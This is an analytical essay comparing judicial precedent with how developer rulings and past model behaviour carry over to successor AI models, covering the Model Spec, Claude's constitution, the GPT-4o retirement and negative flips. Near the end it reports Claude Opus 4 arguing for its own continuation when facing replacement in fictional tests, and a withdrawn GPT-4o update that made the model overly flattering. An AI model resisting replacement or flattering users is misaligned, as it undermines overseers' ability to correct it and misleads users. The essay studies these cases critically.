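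The comparison with case law explains how past decisions shape later ones better than it explains how they bind. As Caputo acknowledges, precedent can bind a judge who disagrees with it. Training a model on a ruling instead changes the model's own tendencies, so if the training succeeds, the ruling has no contrary tendency to override. This resembles appointing a new judge who already agrees with the old ones. The ruling lasts only as long as the developer keeps training successor models to agree with it.

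A separate file of rulings is closer to stare decisis, because the model has to apply them even where its training would have led to a different answer. The developer can give a successor the same file, but two models that read the same fifteen cases may disagree about which are similar to a new case. Software like Chen and Zhang's can make a model adopt the outcome of the precedents it picks, but it can't make the model pick the right ones. A successor can therefore avoid applying a ruling much as a judge does, by distinguishing it from the new case.

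### Which similarities count

Much therefore depends on what makes two cases similar. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that any two cases are alike and unlike in endless ways. Feng and colleagues had experts choose the facts that mattered. If the experts choose the user's age, the collection will show where people's judgments change as the user gets older, but nothing about facts that no expert thought to vary. Caputo also objects that choosing the facts gives the experts too much say in what the public's values turn out to be.

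He wants the public to choose principles instead. If people chose fairness, a model would generate examples of fair and unfair conduct, and people would say which ones matched what they meant. People who chose different principles will sometimes agree about a case. Developers could then use that outcome without settling the disagreement about principles, as judges often do when they agree on who should win but not on why. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

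*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a short paper that sketches a similar procedure, identifies two problems with it. A model that generates examples of fairness is likely to produce ordinary ones, while the useful cases are borderline. Someone also has to decide how much weight each decision carries as a precedent against the others. Most of the argument about stare decisis in courts has been about this second problem, and no experiment described here has tested an answer to it.

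Models may also be poor at judging relevance. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that finding similar texts is not the same as drawing a legal analogy, and that the AI systems of the time struggled to identify the binding part of a court's opinion, partly because courts do not label it. Models have improved quickly since then, and a developer can label the binding part of a ruling when it writes it.

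Cases can also be useful without becoming precedents. People often write a rule with one incident in mind and overlook how it will apply to others. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a tool for testing a group's proposed policy against concrete cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising early results from two other remedies for vague principles. One gives the model instructions based on the conventions lawyers use to interpret statutes, and the other repeatedly rewrites a principle to leave less room for conflicting readings.

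A developer might prefer to rewrite its principles, since one clear principle is easier to maintain than ten thousand cases. But if it discards the cases, later staff will find it harder to tell what the principle was for.

### A public court for AI

In most of these proposals, the developer or people recruited for the purpose decide the cases. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes, as a thought experiment, a public AI Court that would decide some of them. A country's citizens would help write and ratify a constitution for AI, and the law would require or strongly encourage developers to train every powerful model used in that country on the constitution. Anyone who thought an AI system had violated it could bring a case to the AI Court, which would publish its rulings in a collection open to everyone.

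In Abiri's example, the collection includes a ruling against an AI lending system that rejected qualified applicants from some minority neighbourhoods more often than it rejected white applicants with similar finances. Developers would add the case to their training data so that later models learn to avoid the same kind of discrimination.

Abiri thinks such a body of cases is better for training new models than for controlling models already in use. People need time to choose the cases and argue about what they imply, and he considers it neither technically nor economically possible to keep retraining models after release. A lower-court judge can read a new Supreme Court ruling and apply it the same day, but under Abiri's scheme a ruling would mostly take effect when a company replaced its model. Turnover, which endangers precedent in a human court, would therefore be the main way for a precedent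 to reach the models. A decision that the AI Court had overruled would also remain in older models until they went out of use.

Developers could shorten the delay by keeping the rulings in a file that the model consults, which they can update without retraining. But Abiri expects trained models to keep relying on the precedents they have learned. He hopes they will also cite the precedents behind a particular decision, so people can argue that the cases differ or that the court decided the earlier one wrongly.

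A model may cite a precedent that had nothing to do with its decision. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, caution that methods for explaining a model's output are often unreliable. This weakens Abiri's argument but does not defeat it, because a strategic judge may also hide her real reasons, and lawyers can still check whether the cases she cites support the result.

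The AI Court would have authority over the models, much as a supreme court does over lower courts. But its judges would change over the years, and each new bench would have to decide how far to respect the previous bench's rulings.

### Borrowing the law that already exists

Kolt and colleagues set out a broader research programme, *legal alignment*, with three parts. Researchers would design AI systems to comply with existing laws, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide the systems' decisions, and borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes to the person it acts for. Using decided cases to guide AI systems belongs to the second part.

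Kolt and colleagues turn to law mainly for its legitimacy. In a democracy, public institutions make the law openly, and its meaning becomes more complete as real disputes test it and precedents accumulate. Companies, by contrast, mostly write their models' principles themselves and include few concrete applications. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard for safe behaviour that other methods would have to supplement.

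In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that statutes and case law can guide AI systems like a coach, as well as judge them like an umpire. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The law on agents doesn't specify the right hotel, but under it the assistant should act for the user, so it should not book a worse room because that room earns its developer a higher commission.

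This approach would give models the work of thousands of past judges, and no company would have to build up its own case law first. But courts have had little occasion to rule on much of what a model does every day, such as deciding how bluntly to answer a medical question, so developers would still need rulings of their own. Boeglin lists the law's incompleteness among the likely objections to his proposal.

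### What companies do now

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. The document ranks instructions by their source, so that a user can't override OpenAI's most basic rules, and it illustrates many principles with sample requests and better and worse answers. In one pair of examples from the first version, the model should decline to help someone get away with shoplifting, but should describe common shoplifting methods to someone who runs a small shop and wants to prevent it. A lawyer would call the second case distinguishable from the first because the person asking has a different purpose.

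These examples are developer rulings, but OpenAI can drop or reverse one as easily as any other passage by publishing a new dated version of the Spec. In 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people on how its models should respond to contentious requests and changed parts of the Spec where their views differed from it. The examples also leave most of what a model does uncovered. Kolt and colleagues complain that the guidance on a principle as broad as fairness amounts to a few brief scenarios.

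Anthropic's first published constitution for its model Claude, in 2023, was a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document. The new constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgment. It takes priority over Anthropic's more specific guidelines. Anthropic expects to revise it and warns that parts of it may later look badly wrong.

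Where Claude's constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, judged by the text, the company's explanations and its views about particular cases. This is close to Dworkin's account of judging. The company's view of a particular case is evidence of what a principle means, but it does not settle the next case by itself.

The clearest statement on precedent is in the charter that Meta, then called Facebook, issued in 2019 for its Oversight Board. The Board hears appeals about whether the company should have removed a post or left it up. Under the charter, earlier decisions have precedential value, and a panel should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. Panels must explain their decisions publicly. Meta must carry out a decision about a particular post unless doing so could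 break the law, but it may reject the Board's policy recommendations.

| Source of rulings | Does a past ruling bind later decisions? | Who can undo it? | Must anyone publish reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in OpenAI's Model Spec | No, a new version can drop them | OpenAI | No, though OpenAI often explains them |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | No, views on particular cases inform its interpretation, and a new version can change them | Anthropic | No, though Anthropic gives reasons at length |
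| Oversight Board decisions | Not strictly, but they are highly persuasive in similar cases | A later panel, or Meta by changing the policy behind the ruling | Yes |

The Board's members serve limited terms, so its panels will increasingly face rulings made by former members. The charter gives those rulings roughly the same weak presumption that Barrett defended for constitutional precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have not given their own rulings a comparable presumption.

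A company's power over its models resembles vertical precedent, since the company can retrain or withdraw a model that ignores a ruling. Whether the company follows its own rulings is a question of horizontal precedent, and depends on whoever replaces the employees who made them. Even a promise never to change a ruling would last only until later managers dropped it, as the Law Lords in 1966 dropped their rule that their own past decisions bound them.

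A developer has good reasons not to promise so much. A successor model can usually do more than its predecessor, so the facts behind an old ruling may no longer hold. A company might reasonably let a model answer detailed questions about viruses because the model's answers go no further than a textbook. The same ruling could be dangerous if applied to a model that can guide someone through laboratory work.

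But businesses build products around a model's behaviour and users depend on it, which is also a reason for a weak presumption in favour of earlier rulings. The company would publish each important ruling with the facts it relied on, and explain why whenever a later version departed from it. In the virus example, the company could cite the new model's greater knowledge. If it had loosened a safety ruling because a competitor's model was more permissive, it would have to disclose that or give a false reason.

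## Past model behaviour as precedent for later models

Developer rulings cover only a small part of what a model does. Suppose that for a year a model has told parents the usual dose of a children's painkiller, although nobody at the company ruled that it should. Its successor might do the same for several reasons. The company may have trained it to imitate the old model's answers. The company may have noticed that parents found those answers useful and trained the successor to give similar ones. Or the successor may give the dose because its predecessor did, although its training would otherwise have led it to refuse.

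Past behaviour is a *cause* when the successor merely imitates it, *evidence* when it shows the developer what people want, and an *authority* when the successor defers to it. Only authority is precedent. Roberts and Gibbs followed precedent because they would have voted the other way if the earlier case had never happened, and a successor model would have to meet the same test. (This distinction and the comparisons with courts below are the author's own. The findings about models come from the researchers and companies named with them.)

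### Habits that pass from one model to the next

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a technique known as distillation, or reuse a model's outputs in later training. Unplanned habits can spread this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly because the model had begun to put creatures in its metaphors. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In training, the reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

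GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes the increase to a loop in which the reward favours answers that mention goblins, the company reuses some of those answers as training examples, and the model trained on them mentions goblins more. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the loop. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the faulty reward, so the reward may also have affected the new model directly.

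Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the models to mention goblins, and when GPT-5.5 did so, it was not out of deference to GPT-5.1. Once the company understood the cause, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

Traits can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to them, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. For example, researchers instruct one model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. When they train a second model on the numbers alone, it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. If this happened easily, a developer that reused old outputs might pass on traits that no word filter could catch.

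Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (a method called LoRA) but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One model, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. Without them, it did so in about 13%, not far above the 8.9% before training. The researchers could not look inside OpenAI's training service, where an earlier study had found the effect reliably. Still, hidden signals seem a poor general explanation of why successors resemble their predecessors. The goblins have a simpler explanation, since the word itself was in the training data.

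### Right answers that a successor loses

Later models also fail to repeat much of what their predecessors did well. Researchers call it a *negative flip* when a new model gets a question wrong that the old one answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey.

That example comes from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which compared old and new versions of small open models on six tests. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among five updates.

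| Test | Old model's right answers that the new one got wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7–29.3% | −0.6 to +14.2 points |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29.4–47.2% | +1.1 to +7.6 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 2.6–23.6% | +3.1 to +35.6 points |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5.2–55.2% | +1.8 to +32.0 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4–25.4% | +1.2 to +18.3 points |
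| MBPP (programming) | 10.1–14.0% | +2.2 to +15.0 points |

Overall accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, so a company that looked only at average scores would have seen almost uniform progress.

Many of the multiple-choice flips are probably lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat. On GPQA the old models got only about 30% of the questions right, where guessing would score 25%, and flips on both multiple-choice tests were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the rates for today's largest models may be quite different. The tests also cover only questions with a known right answer, so they don't show how often successors depart from their predecessors on matters of judgement, such as whether to give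 parents the dose, where precedent would matter most.

Developers can train a successor to keep more of its predecessor's right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that capped the rate of negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, at zero or some fixed maximum. That work approximated the cap by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method for image classifiers that protects accuracy on existing categories, but warns that the model may then learn new ones less well.

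A cap on flips protects an earlier model's answers only where the developer already knows them to be right. It therefore differs from stare decisis, which matters when the later judge thinks the earlier answer was wrong.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending 10% of questions back to the old model, choosing those on which the new one seemed most likely to have got worse. Only one of the three trials they report showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. This resembles Barrett's weak presumption, under which a justice who is unsure leaves the old ruling alone. But the old model gets the question because it seems more likely to be right, so its answer is still treated as evidence rather than authority.

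### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought it back as an option. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o community (2026) accused the company of breaking public promises about how long the model would remain available.

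Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. One user with a creative business called losing the model without notice a "huge blow". Lai also linked users' loss of choice to protests about their rights.

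*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered the whole episode, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its responses, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and only 11% personalised support or a history of working together. A post could count under two headings. Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), and Wu used a language model to classify the posts.

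By the standards of American courts, some of these users have much stronger claims than others. Someone who built a business around GPT-4o is much like a company that signed a contract because of a ruling. Attachment to the model is closer to the looser kind of reliance that the Supreme Court counted in *Casey* and refused to count in *Dobbs*. The larger group in Lai's sample would have no claim under *Dobbs*.

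People using the hashtag, though, asked for GPT-4o itself rather than for a GPT-5 that behaved like it. A company can run an old model beside the new one, but a court cannot keep a retired judge available for litigants who preferred him. The protest got users about six more months of access. Programmers kept some access after that, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were making their own substitutes.

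GPT-4o did influence its successors, but as evidence of what customers liked, which OpenAI could weigh against its other aims. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. The company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, only about four months after releasing it.

### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

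Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then developed a procedure and published a support page. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the promises for going beyond those of other AI labs but wanted practical ways to preserve access to old models.

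These promises govern how Anthropic treats old models but don't limit how it builds new ones. Anthropic could keep all of them and still release a successor with none of Claude Sonnet 3.6's habits. Keeping the weights does preserve a usable record, which precedent would need, because the company can run the old model again and see how it answers a question.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. It kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter after the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose Opus 3 because it had been its best-aligned model at release, researchers found it interesting, and many users loved it. The company added that it was "not committing to similar actions for every model". The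 Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* also described the arrangement as an exception.

A court that made a disclaimer like Anthropic's would be trying to decide a case without setting a precedent. Under Horty's reason model, that is hard once the court has given its reasons. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic retires another model that is as loved and as interesting, and no more expensive to run, it should keep that one available too or explain the difference. But nothing obliges Anthropic to reason this way, and its disclaimer suggests it does not intend to.

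In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form in future models. Anthropic published the remark but made no promise about it.

### A successor model and a new judge

The objections in this part, and the replies to them, are the author's own except where they name a source.

A new judge can look up her predecessors' decisions and usually finds the reasons for them. Earlier models have left far more outputs than anyone could read. Most of these outputs come without reasons, and nothing in them marks a holding. They also conflict, since a model may answer the same question differently on different days. Canavotto showed that contradictory precedents can still constrain a judge, but they do so through the reasons earlier judges gave.

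A consistent pattern might carry more weight than any single output, as settled case law does in civil-law countries. If the old model gave parents the dose 99 times in 100, perhaps its successor should treat the question as settled. But a line of court decisions carries weight partly because several judges had a chance to disagree, and a million answers from one model are more like one judge's opinion printed a million times. OpenAI's goblins were also a persistent pattern, and nobody considered their persistence a reason to keep them.

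A company could instead choose a few hundred outputs, write down the reasons for them, and publish them as decisions that later models should follow. This would reduce the number of outputs to consider and supply the missing reasons. But in choosing the outputs, the company is ruling on them. The old model has supplied a case and a proposed answer, much as a lower court does when its judgment goes to appeal, and its behaviour gains authority only through the company's ruling.

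A developer can also retrain a successor model, which a president cannot do to a judge after appointing her. Precedent is useful partly because it restrains judges whom nobody else controls. A developer that wants the new model to behave like the old one can train it to do so. If the developer wants different behaviour, a model that deferred to its predecessor would only make that harder to achieve.

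Developers have less control than this objection implies. OpenAI did not intend the goblins, and the developers of the models that Sheng and Lu tested presumably did not mean for them to lose right answers. When a successor's training had unintended effects, published decisions would give the model something to follow and testers something to check it against. The objection is sound for deliberate changes. Any restraint on those has to apply to the company, because it can retrain the model to ignore the old decisions.

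Deferring to past behaviour could also entrench a harmful habit. Wu recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable. If past behaviour had authority, every week the update stayed in use would have strengthened the case for flattery. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so some of what the protesters valued may have been what the company wanted to remove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If a harmful habit caused users' reliance, that reliance is a weak reason to keep the habit, although many people may miss a model that never harmed them.

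Anthropic reports that in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. If such a model's outputs were binding on later models, it could pass on its values through its answers to ordinary questions. Rasmusen saw a similar danger in letting a judge use a bankruptcy opinion to settle the law on abortion.

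One remedy is to bind models to the published decisions, as vertical precedent binds lower courts, and let only people overrule those decisions. A successor would follow them and report any that it would have decided differently. The company could still withdraw a flattering model within days. This rule would stop a successor from quietly abandoning a good decision, but people could still overrule one for a bad reason, or leave a bad one in place because nobody reads the reports.

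Even when nobody has selected or published a model's behaviour as precedent, it should still constrain the developer a little. If many people have come to depend on the behaviour, they deserve notice and an explanation before it changes. Two weeks' notice was probably too short for someone whose business ran on GPT-4o, even though the model's removal the previous August had been a warning.
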